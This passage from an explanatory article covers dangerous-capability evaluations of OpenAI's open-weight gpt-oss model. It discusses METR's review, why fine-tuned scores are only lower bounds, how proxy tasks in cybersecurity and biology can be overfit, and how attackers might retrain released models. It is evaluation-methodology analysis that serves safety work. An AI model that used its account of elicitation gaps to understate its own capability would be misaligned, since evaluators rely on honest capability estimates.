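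METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It considers five of the urgent ones implemented. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI addressed only in part. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasons for them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how far either model was from the thresholds.

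METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

### A score that someone reached and a score that nobody could exceed

Let s(r) be a model's true score after fine-tuning with recipe r, which here includes the data, prompts and tools as well as the training settings. The most the model could do is

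M = the highest s(r) over every recipe that the relevant people could carry out

An evaluator can try only some of these recipes. The best score from those tried is at most M, so it is a lower bound on what the model could do. Suppose the evaluator tries three recipes, and the threshold for concern is 70%.

| Recipe | Development tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41% | 40% |
| A | 58% | 55% |
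| B | 66% | 62% |
| C | 63% | 64% |

The evaluator chooses B because it did best on the development tasks, and reports its score of 62%. Choosing C after seeing the test scores would risk reporting a score that was high by luck. With 400 independent test tasks, the 95% interval for B runs from about 57% to 67%, so chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain why it fell short of 70%. METR's protocol requires such a check. If the interval includes the threshold, evaluators must collect more results or treat the model as having crossed it.

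But the interval describes only recipe B. A fourth recipe might score 75%, and testing B on more tasks wouldn't reveal that. If B had scored 75% on a sound test, that result alone would have shown that the model could pass the threshold. Fine-tuning is therefore better at showing that a model could be dangerous than at ruling this out.

Evaluators can allow for untested recipes by adding a margin to the measured score. If later work has typically raised the scores of similar models by ten points, an evaluator who measured 62% might plan for 72%, which is above the threshold. METR recommends an adjustment of this kind, and notes that anyone deciding whether to publish a model's parameters must account for later fine-tuning. The adjusted figure is a forecast, and could be too low if the next improvement is larger than earlier ones.

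Given the effort that went into the gpt-oss study, attackers are less likely to find a much better fine-tuning recipe, at least if they have fewer resources than OpenAI. However, Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the most the model could do, because their training dataset was fairly small and left out some skills, their tools were simple, and further pretraining might have added knowledge that their method could not.

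The records of failed hacking attempts also suggest that the model could do better. It often managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon. Better supporting software might correct some of these faults without teaching the model anything about security. However, none of the additional methods the researchers tried raised its score by more than four points.

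What a model could do also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve 75% of them at least once. They think a well-funded attacker might manage this when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

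The result also depends on what the study assumed about attackers. Assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so the fine-tuned score may exceed what a novice could reach alone. But a novice could download a model that someone else had fine-tuned. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the retrained version, which its review did not cover.

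A lower bound on what gpt-oss can do remains valid, but it can stop being reassuring as training methods and supporting tools improve, even if the model's parameters stay the same. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. A year later, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical. Attackers with access to stronger models may also use them to help adapt older ones.

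### Training towards a proxy

Evaluators can't ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they use safer tasks that require some of the same skills. Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on these tasks without making it equally good at carrying out a real attack.

One proxy in the gpt-oss study, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not outperformed human experts, so METR expected it to weigh heavily in deciding whether a model was High. METR recommended fine-tuning on data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added such data.

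If the model had then passed the expert level, that could have meant either that it had become good at finding mistakes in real laboratory work or that it had learned which kinds of mistakes people tend to put into exercises. Testing it on a random split of similar exercises would not distinguish between the two, as with other shortcuts in fine-tuning data.

The model stayed below the expert level. A low score after targeted training is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low score without such training, because the training gave the model a chance to learn the skill and to pick up shortcuts. However, the training may have been poor, or it may have damaged abilities the model already had.

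A new test, TroubleshootingBench, helped to check the result. Scientists wrote its questions about laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, so a model could not have memorized the questions from the web. The questions were also less like the added training data. o3 scored below the expert level on this test too, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3.

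Overfitting to a proxy can also make a model look safer than it is. An evaluator who keeps the recipe with the best proxy score may discard one that would have worked better for a real attack. For example, a recipe that quickly teaches a model to solve short hacking puzzles might make it worse at patiently exploring a large network. The evaluator would then get a puzzle score close to the highest possible but seriously underestimate what the model could do to the network. Testing every recipe on several kinds of task reduces this risk, but only for the skills those tasks cover.
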